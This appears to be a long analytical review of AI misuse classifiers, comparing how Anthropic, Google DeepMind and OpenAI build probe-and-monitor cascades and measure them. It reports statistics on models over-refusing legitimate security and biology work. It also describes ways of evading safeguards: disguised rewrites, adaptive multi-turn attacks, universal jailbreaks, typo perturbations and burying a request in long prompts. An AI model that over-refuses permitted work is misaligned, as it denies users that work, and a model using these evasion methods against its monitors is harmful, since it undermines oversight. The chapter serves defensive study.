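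In September Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. Consistent with the cost rule, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cyber-attacks because the model is more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests.

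The most serious failure that Anthropic reported in 2026 came from an internal setting, not a threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, according to which the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no flags to review.

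Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind existed.

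## Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind built a probe cascade to catch people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyber-attacks. A high enough probe score flags the prompt outright, whereas in Anthropic's system a high score only leads to a second check. Kramár and colleagues developed and tested the design on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model. Their classifiers read only what the user sends, not Gemini's answers.

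### Why cyber misuse is hard to screen

A question about a software flaw doesn't stand out from ordinary traffic the way a question about purifying a restricted chemical does, because the people who defend computer systems study the same flaws as the people who attack them. Harmful cyber requests also look somewhat like ordinary coding requests, which are far more common. Kramár and colleagues use the term *hard negatives* for harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, such as a question in their data about how attackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

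Language models themselves often fail to tell the two apart. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The tasks may explain some of that gap, since students analysing malware have to use such terms. The models also refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they were authorised, but 13.7% when those prompts were reworded to leave that statement out. This drop is harder to attribute to the tasks, which stayed the same.

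Sometimes a prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the request is benign or high-risk. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts agreed on 50 requests that were clearly benign, 50 that were high-risk and 50 that were ambiguous. In the ambiguous ones, the user often hadn't said whose system it was or whether they had permission to test it, and no classifier can recover that information from the text.

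### Two thresholds instead of one

The probe scores each prompt. The system clears prompts that score at or below a lower threshold and flags those that score at or above an upper one. Prompts that score between the two go to a language model, which follows written instructions for detecting cyber misuse and makes the final decision.

Under either design, a harmful prompt with a very low score gets through unreviewed, and the probe's mistake harms the victims of the attack. If a harmless prompt gets a very high score, the operator of a single-threshold system pays for a review that can correct the mistake, but in a two-threshold system nobody reviews the prompt and the mistake harms the user.

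The upper threshold saves few reviews when harm is rare. In the worked example from the first section, the first stage escalated 50,090 conversations, of which 95 were harmful. Automatically flagging the top-scoring tenth instead would have saved about 5,000 reviews, but at least 98% of the flagged conversations would have been harmless, even if that tenth included all 95 harmful ones. The savings look larger on test data, where attacks are common. Kramár and colleagues list about 20,000 attacks and 34,000 ordinary prompts in theirs.

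A better argument for the upper threshold is that the second stage also makes mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.7% of a set of known jailbreaks, while the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4%. Sending every high-scoring prompt to Flash would let it clear some attacks that the probe had caught.

To find good pairs of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more of the prompts, working inward from both ends of its ranking, clearing the lowest scores and flagging the highest. Each prompt moved to the probe saves one call to the language model and can change the error, which falls if the probe is right where the model was wrong. Moves at one end don't affect those at the other, so the algorithm can always choose whichever adds the least error per call saved. This gives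 the lowest error available for each number of calls.

For some budgets, the best policy switches at random between two pairs of thresholds, though the policy with the lowest error of all never needs to switch. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds anyway, because an attacker can exploit randomness by resending a request until it gets through.

### How the weights set the threshold

Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates on their data sets into a single weighted average. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They want the system almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but they accept an occasional flag on a harmless security question.

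According to their overview of the data, they used only short ordinary prompts and short attacks to set the probe's threshold. The weight of 2 therefore affects how they score a finished classifier but not where its threshold lies. If f is the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and m is the share of attacks missed, the threshold minimises

(50·f + 5·m)/55.

Raising the threshold lowers f and raises m. It is worth doing as long as each percentage point taken off f adds less than ten points to m. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, so a point off f was worth up to fifty points of missed attacks, and the threshold ended up much higher. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight because the earlier one led to very high miss rates. They published both sets of results, which for the selected probe were:

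| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False positives, short hard negatives | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 10.0% |

Part of the difference may come from the choice of probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so changing the error weights can also change which version they keep.

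Whether the probe or the language model looks better depends on the weights. With misses weighted 5, Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe has 2.64%. With misses weighted 1, Flash has 1.32% and the probe has 0.88%.

These weights apply to error rates, so how much one missed attack counts relative to one false alarm depends on the base rate. If a fraction b of prompts are attacks, weighting f ten times as heavily as m amounts to treating one missed attack as (1 − b)/(10·b) times as bad as one false alarm. That is about 1,000 times as bad at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 100,000 times at 1 in a million. Kramár and colleagues don't give a base rate for Gemini, so there is no way to tell which trade-off they chose.

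The weights also do not account for severity, since missing a beginner's clumsy question counts as much as missing a request that would complete a working attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, comes closer to measuring severity because it scores each answer by how much the answer would reduce the remaining effort needed to carry out an attack.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately set the threshold on one kind of traffic and tested it on another. The ordinary prompts in the validation data were unrelated to coding, while those in the test data were all coding prompts. This test is harder than the usual one on a random held-out sample, and closer to what happens when usage changes after launch. The statistical guarantee of Tong and colleagues, described in the first section, would not apply here because it depends on future harmless cases resembling those in the sample.

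### What the cascade gained

The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model. Its weighted error was slightly higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), but lower than that of the smaller Flash-Lite (3.71%). A cascade in which the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, that would mean sending 2% of them to Flash. The main text instead gives 8% for the cascade, which would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending every prompt, and an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper cascade that still beats Flash, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. All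 the figures are under 10%, but an operator planning a budget can't be sure of the exact saving.

The improvement depends on which prompts go to Flash. If the probe sent a random 8%, the cascade's error would be 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or about 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The cascade beats Flash only if the probe is more accurate than Flash on the prompts it decides itself. That requires at least 23% of the probe's weighted error to come from the 8% of prompts in the middle band. This is plausible because the probe wrongly flagged fewer short hard negatives than Flash (6.7% against 14.1%) but missed more attacks spread over several turns (26% against 14%). Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the cascade worse. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

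Kramár and colleagues warn that most points on their cost curve have overlapping 95% intervals, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Applying their formula to the published error rates gives Flash an interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.4%, which reflects only the limited size of the test set. The probe's interval measures how much the result would vary if they trained another 100 versions and again picked the best. The cascade's interval comes mostly from the probe's.

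Some of the test sets also seem to be very small. Every published false positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set has 61 conversations and that a single error moves the rate by 1.6 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best operating point. They defend this by saying that they varied only one parameter, but it still favours the cascade slightly. The results are good evidence that a cascade can come close to Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost, but much weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

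### Why long prompts defeat an average

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. To test the probes at this length, Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. They also built harmless prompts of the same kind, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +5, each token of harmless code scores −1, and the system flags a prompt whose average is above zero. In a prompt of n tokens, the average is

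(5 × 100 − (n − 100))/n = 600/n − 1.

The request alone scores +5. With 500 tokens of code around it, the average falls to zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, which is so close to the score for code with no harmful request that no threshold can reliably separate the two.

An attention probe uses a weighted average instead of a plain one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps, but not enough, because in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the 100 harmful ones would still have less than 2% of the total weight even if each had 150 times the weight of a harmless one.

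Taking the maximum token score removes the dilution, because the harmful request scores +5 however much code surrounds it. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. A threshold set on short prompts is therefore too low for long ones.

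Both problems appear in the results:

| How the probe combines its token scores | Missed attacks in long prompts | False positives on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, applied to a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

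The selected probe combines the two approaches. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. As in Anthropic's probe, averaging reduces the effect of one odd token, and harmless text outside the window does not affect the score.

Training on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations were too large to fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. After about 2,500 candidates, the search produced a design that also relies on maximum scores and missed 4.8% of long attacks, with 1.7% false positives. However, the search used feedback from some long prompts.

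*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) offers some evidence of the same pattern in a different task. It compares ways of detecting made-up facts in long answers, and taking the maximum gave the best average result in all six of its long-answer tests. For one model, the maximum's lead over the plain average grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The prompts also differed between the two settings, so length may not be the whole explanation.

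### Unfamiliar prompts and deliberate attacks

Long prompts are one example of *distribution shift*, in which a classifier is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on. Conversations that gradually become harmful are another, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of them. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help.

Much smaller changes, such as typing mistakes, can also make a probe miss malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi of the security company Zenity trained probes to detect malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. With the false positive rate at 1%, a probe that read only the last token of each message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts, but 85.4% after the researchers added about three ordinary typing mistakes per message. Most probes that combined scores from many tokens lost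 less than one percentage point, so designs like the selected probe should be less affected. However, these probes lost more when mistakes ran through the whole message.

Unfamiliar data reduced the probe's performance more than typing mistakes did. David and colleagues found that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time when the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts, but only 81% to 92% of the time when they came from a data set not used in training. One partial remedy is to add a short classification instruction after the user's text and read the activations there. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that this consistently improves detection on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it tested only single chat-style messages, not long prompts or conversations.

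Attackers can also create distribution shift on purpose. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests in disguised form. Because a disguise can accidentally make a request harmless, they checked that Gemini's response was still harmful by comparing it with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised requests, compared with 34% for Pro and 21% for Flash. A cascade misses any disguised request that scores below its lower threshold.

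They also gave an attacking model up to ten turns per request and told it after each turn whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Ten turns with this feedback worked no better than ten fresh attempts. This result is not reassuring, because fresh attempts are easy to make. Their best attacking prompt succeeded 26% of the time on a single try. If that chance applied equally to every request and every try, at least one of ten tries would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure is lower because some requests are much harder to disguise than others.

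Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures applied to users, not just to single prompts. Someone who needs ten tries will usually have several prompts flagged, so an operator who counts flags per account could notice them even if the last try gets past the probe.

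### Deployment

Google has deployed cyber-misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They don't report the live system's thresholds, its escalation rate, how many users it flags, or what happens to a flagged prompt. Anthropic, by contrast, has published rates on production traffic.

If 100 of every million prompts were attacks and the selected probe performed as it did on short prompts in testing, it would, on its own, flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless prompts, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Coding prompts are probably harder than average for a cyber classifier, so the false positive rate across all traffic may be lower. Even at a tenth of the test rate, nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, so a flag would justify a closer look but not suspending the account.

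Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, the design doesn't read the model's answers. Kramár and colleagues call probes on model outputs an important next step. For a later model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists safeguards that operate while the model is running, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Trusted access can provide evidence of who is asking and whether they have permission, which the ambiguous security requests lack.

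## OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor for biology

OpenAI's first stage for biological risk flags any text about biology, harmful or not, and a slower model then processes everything flagged. OpenAI describes this design in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model that browses the web and runs code for users. OpenAI had no firm evidence that this model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could, which required extra safeguards under OpenAI's own rules.

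### How the two stages work

The first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether text relates to biology. The second is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It decides which category of a threat taxonomy, if any, the agent's response belongs to, and so whether the user may see it. The main categories are:

- *biological weaponization*, help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders
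- *high-risk dual use*, help that would meaningfully assist someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine
- *low-risk dual use*, general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work

In every turn of every conversation, the system scans the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse weaponization requests and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, so the two stages mostly matter when that training fails.

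The second stage sorts answers into categories, so OpenAI can apply different rules to different users. It planned a trusted-access programme in which vetted researchers would get detailed dual-use answers but no help with weaponization.

### The case for filtering by topic

If the first stage scores harm, the cheapest model has to make the hardest judgement, and a user's stated purpose can mislead it. Campbell and colleagues found that language models refused student cyber-defenders more often when the students said they were authorised. A topic filter doesn't need to consider the user's purpose. A vaccine researcher's question and a threat involving the same virus are both about biology, so both should reach the second stage regardless of how they are worded.

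The filter still depends on how a case looks, because topic is part of presentation. But topic is harder to remove than a threatening tone, since an answer that helps someone grow a virus has to contain some biology. This is a good reason to scan answers as well as questions. OpenAI has not published a test of whether tone or stated purpose changes the filter's scores, so this argument is based only on the filter's design.

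Topic filtering also makes recall easier to measure, because biology questions are far more common than real cases of misuse. OpenAI chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of the biology-related content in a sample resembling production traffic.

Random audits are also more likely to find conversations that a topic filter misses. Suppose 20,000 of every million conversations are about biology and the filter misses 4% of them, or 800. A team that read 3,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 800, compared with 1.6% for the five missed conversations in the first section's example.

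### What the published figures measure

OpenAI tested each stage separately:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to recognise | Biology-related content | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use content |
| Test examples | A sample resembling production traffic | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed |
| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
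| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The 96% is the share of all biology conversations that the filter catches, and its recall on harmful ones could be higher or lower. If 100 of the 20,000 biology conversations were harmful, the 800 that the filter misses could include all 100 or none.

The synthetic labels make this gap harder to see. They presumably come from another model, and if that model also failed to recognise a disguised request as biology, the test would count the request as off-topic. The filter could then miss the request without lowering its measured recall.

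The second stage's 83.8% recall comes from a much harder test, which OpenAI built partly from attacks that had beaten an earlier version and partly from cases on the border between high and low risk. The two recall figures can't be multiplied (giving about 80%) to estimate the cascade's recall, because the first describes ordinary biology and the second describes unusually difficult cases.

The second stage's precision depends on what share of its test examples were harmful, which OpenAI doesn't report. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples. If a quarter were, the figure is about 15%. Ordinary biology questions, such as a student's homework, should be much easier to classify, so these figures don't measure how often the system blocks them. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to get higher recall, and that the system will sometimes block safe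 uses.

### What topic filtering costs

The second stage has to review nearly all legitimate biology traffic. At the published recall and precision, for every 100 biology conversations, the first stage flags 96 of them and about 34 conversations on other topics. The escalation rate is therefore about 1.3 times biology's share of all traffic. The second stage would process 2.6% of conversations if that share were 2%, and 6.5% if it were 5%. OpenAI doesn't publish biology's share or the escalation rate.

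A better topic filter can remove only the 34 mistakes, because even a perfect one would escalate every question about houseplants or blood tests. Anthropic's first stage scores harm instead, so improving it can reduce the number of harmless scientific questions it escalates.

Each new domain also needs its own filter, plus a taxonomy and expert-labelled examples for the second stage. OpenAI's precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent covered both biological and chemical risks, but the card describes a classifier and a taxonomy only for biology. Each added domain sends more legitimate traffic to the second stage.

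The filter's most important safety weakness is that harmful content it doesn't recognise as biology gets no further review. This can be more likely when an agent works on a scientific project, because some steps are mostly code or arithmetic. Users might also combine pieces of information that are harmless separately.

OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility but considers the risk low. Its evidence is an experiment in which people without a biosafety background took 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. They scored 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on abrin, a plant toxin. On anthrax, they scored 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the experiment to detect only a large effect. It expects a real attacker to need weeks or months, so an hour-long quiz is weak evidence about what someone could gather slowly.

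### What happens to flagged accounts

OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human experts review the flagged accounts, and OpenAI can ban the users, try to stop them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. A pattern of suspicious questions can therefore lead to a ban even if the system blocked every answer.

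OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. Every red-teamer active in that period reached the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process catches people who attack the system constantly. A patient attacker would produce far fewer suspicious conversations. OpenAI also doesn't report how many legitimate biologists reach the same queue.

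### The single monitor of April 2025

Three months before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a single reasoning monitor for biological and chemical risk. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports 98.7% recall for the monitor and doesn't mention a topic filter.

That figure comes from recorded conversations. In about a thousand hours of attacks, red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated what the monitor would have blocked and found that it would have missed four. If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval for recall on attacks of this kind would be about 96.7% to 99.6%.

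The test included no harmless conversations, so it didn't measure false positives, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also didn't measure what attackers do after being blocked, because the red-teamers had already finished. OpenAI acknowledges this second limit and says it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who change their approach.

Later testing showed how much that limit matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards over four rounds, while OpenAI patched the system during the testing. OpenAI reports that the institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and says it patched all seven. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which made its job easier than a real attacker's would be.

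The monitor's score fell from 98.7% in April to 83.8% in July, but the July test set included misses like the monitor's earlier four. A monitor retested only on its own misses would score zero, so the drop doesn't show that the monitor got worse. Putting a topic filter in front of the same monitor saves money, but it can't raise recall and may lower it.

### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained its models to respond to dangerous questions. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether policy allowed the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argues that this approach is brittle when the user's intent is unclear, and that it works especially badly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed answer to the same question would help an attacker.

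*Safe-completions* training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the limits policy sets for the answer, so the model no longer has to decide whether the user is good or bad. A student and a would-be attacker who ask how a virus spreads can both get a textbook explanation, but neither gets a laboratory procedure.

OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, which it had trained to refuse, and ran controlled experiments. It reports that safe completions improved safety, particularly on dual-use prompts, reduced the severity of the remaining failures, and made the models substantially more helpful.

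Safe completions do little to reduce the topic filter's work. The filter doesn't assess intent, and a safe explanation of how a virus spreads is still about biology, so the filter should escalate it as before. Safe completions could also add to the reasoning monitor's work, because a general answer to a dual-use question takes more reading than a refusal and may fall closer to the line between explanation and instruction.

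If training usually keeps unreviewed answers vague, a first-stage miss does less harm, so the loss L in the cost rule is smaller and a higher threshold would be justified. But a jailbreak that gets past the training can produce a fully detailed answer, and an operator who had raised the threshold would be less likely to catch it.

### The 2026 versions

In July 2026 OpenAI added activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to the two larger models in its GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra. The probes can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also says that the system scans "certain conversations" and blocks unsafe outputs. "Certain conversations" could mean that coverage is narrower than it was for ChatGPT agent, or it could refer only to conversations that a first stage had escalated.

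OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure doesn't measure precision, because lowering a threshold would produce the same increase even if most of the extra blocks were mistakes. OpenAI expected some inconvenience for harmless users and let them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

The two-stage design is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and says that the system scans all conversations. The first stage now looks for two topics, cybersecurity and biology/chemistry. It combines an updated version of the older topic classifiers with new ones that read the model's activations, and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it.

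Escalating on any flag raises recall most when the classifiers make different mistakes. Two classifiers that each miss 4% of biology content will together miss 0.16% if their misses are independent, but still 4% if they miss the same content. Escalating on any flag also sends both classifiers' false positives to the second stage.

The second stage is a specially trained reasoning model that classifies each response under the threat taxonomy and blocks the high-risk ones. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also keeps the activation probes from GPT-5.6. When a probe detects a pattern suggesting that Astra is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Like Anthropic's first stage, these probes detect signs of harm, so OpenAI no longer relies on topic alone to select answers for further review.

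Filtering by topic suits cybersecurity less well than biology because, as Kramár and colleagues noted, harmful cyber requests resemble ordinary coding requests. If OpenAI defines the topic broadly, the second stage has to review a lot of ordinary programming, but a narrow definition may leave attack steps that look like routine code unreviewed. Before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

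The second stage's policy also affects people who defend computer systems. OpenAI restricts some dual-use work, such as developing chained exploits, to users in its trusted-access programme. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is real. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing them, its completion rate was 2.4% without trusted access and 92% with it. The policy therefore blocks almost all of this work for unverified defenders, even though the first stage may have identified the topic correctly.

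OpenAI now responds to flagged accounts in more graduated steps. It can add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, limit access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It can also switch a higher-risk account to a stricter version of Astra trained to refuse more dual-use requests, so a user's history can affect how the model answers a new question.

Better training also means the second stage receives fewer harmful answers. On OpenAI's test of severe biology prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. A monitor with unchanged error rates would catch less than a twentieth as many harmful answers to these prompts but wrongly flag about as many harmless ones, so its precision would fall. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

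The Astra card no longer gives recall and precision for each stage, or the minimum recall used to set the topic threshold. It reports how the whole system performs on difficult examples, and for the reasoning monitor it reports only that performance is comparable to the GPT-5.5 monitor's. A combined figure avoids the mistake of multiplying two unrelated recall rates, but it doesn't show whether the topic filter failed to flag a missed case or the reasoning monitor read it and let it through. Neither this card nor the ChatGPT agent card gives the escalation rate, so outsiders can't work out how much the second stage costs to run.

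SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

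## An experiment in detecting high-stakes conversations, and what wording does to the score

The filters at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI look for particular topics or kinds of misuse. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect high-stakes conversations on any subject. They published their labelling method, their cascade rule and examples of prompts the probe misclassified, so their experiment shows in some detail what a low-compute classifier learns when trained to judge severity from text.

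### What counts as high-stakes

Under the experiment's definition, a conversation is high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice qualifies, even though nobody means any harm. This definition is close to severity, so a high score is a reason to look more closely at a conversation but isn't a sign of misuse.

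OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. When McKenzie and colleagues simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so they split the job into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations that shared a subject and a type of user. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant's waste is killing fish, while another class loses interest in its compost heap. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, matching the two in tone, length, language and style. This produced about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi.

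GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and its own confidence in that rating on the same scale. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, then labelled scores of 1 to 3 "low-stakes" and scores of 8 to 10 "high-stakes". They also removed messages dominated by words that gave away the label, but this only partly worked, since a classifier that only counts words still reaches 88.9% accuracy on the training data. The best predictors of high stakes include "crisis", "safety" and "emergency", and the best predictors of low stakes include "minor", "simple" and "whiskers".

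For testing, the team took six existing datasets, had GPT-4o rate the cases in the same way, again removed those with middle scores, and balanced each set so that exactly half its cases were high-stakes. Team members also rated 20 cases from each set by hand, with two people rating each case.

| Test set | Contents | Cases | Two people agree | A person agrees with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
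| Aya Redteaming | Short prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 85% | 92% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% | 84% |

### How well the probe did

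The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It does not depend on the threshold or the base rate.

The best probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at the 31st of its 80 layers. Its average AUROC across the six test sets was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. Llama 3.3 70B itself scored 0.929 when asked directly whether each conversation was high-stakes, although another table in the paper gives 0.970. A classifier trained on word statistics did much worse than the probe on the test sets, so the probe had learned more than which words indicate high stakes.

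A classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that matter when a flag affects a user. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 70% of the probe's flags at that threshold would be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models could be used alone where false positives directly affect users.

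A higher false positive rate is acceptable when the probe is used as a first stage, because a false positive only leads to a second look. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a rate of 20% to 40% could be reasonable, and recall at those rates is much higher.

That advice also limits how much computation the cascade can save. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, and 140 billion for the 70B model. The paper bases its claim that the probe is around a million times more efficient on these ratios, which are about one million and eight and a half million. They assume that Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. But if the first stage flags 20% to 40% of harmless conversations, the second stage must process at least that share of them, so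 total computation falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 5.

### The missing middle

Leaving out conversations scored 4 to 7 makes all of these results look better than they would in use. The probe was tested only on clear cases, such as telling a 2 from a 9, but a deployed probe also has to score the 5s and 6s.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe ranks 92% of pairs correctly when both cases are clear, 75% when one is borderline and 55% when both are. If three in ten real cases on each side of the line were borderline, its AUROC would fall from 0.92 to about 0.82. The true drop could be smaller or larger, but AUROC would almost certainly fall. The false positive rate would rise too, because the low-stakes cases most likely to score too high are the ones that would have received a 4 or a 5. An operator also can't use data without cases near the line to decide where high stakes begin.

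The filter removes cases that GPT-4o rated as doubtful, which are not always the ones people find doubtful. In the hand-rated cases, two people agreed on high or low only 78% of the time overall, even though GPT-4o had rated none of them as doubtful. On the Aya prompts they agreed 58% of the time, when about 50% would be expected by chance. With 20 cases per set, the 58% could be off by 20 points either way. People agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other, which McKenzie and colleagues take as support for its labels. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings are a fair average of human opinion. But GPT-4o wrote the training messages and labelled both them and the tests, so a probe that had learned GPT-4o's particular habits would also score well, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

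GPT-4o also rated only text. If wording skews its severity ratings, the labels contain that error, and no test against those labels can reveal it. The size of the gap in the middle is also uncertain, because the paper gives the confidence cut-off for the test sets as 8 in one place and 6 in another.

### Sending on the cases nearest the median

McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. The probe scores every case, and a language model then scores the k% of cases whose probe scores lie closest to the median, from percentile 50 − k/2 to percentile 50 + k/2. The final score for those cases is the average of the two. The reasoning is that the probe's scores are least certain in the middle, so a second score helps most there.

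In the paper's tests, sending the 40% of cases with scores nearest the median to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the same AUROC as sending it every case, and this rule consistently beat sending the highest or the lowest scores. However, half the cases in the test sets are high-stakes, so the median falls right on the boundary between the two groups, whereas in real traffic the median case is an ordinary harmless conversation.

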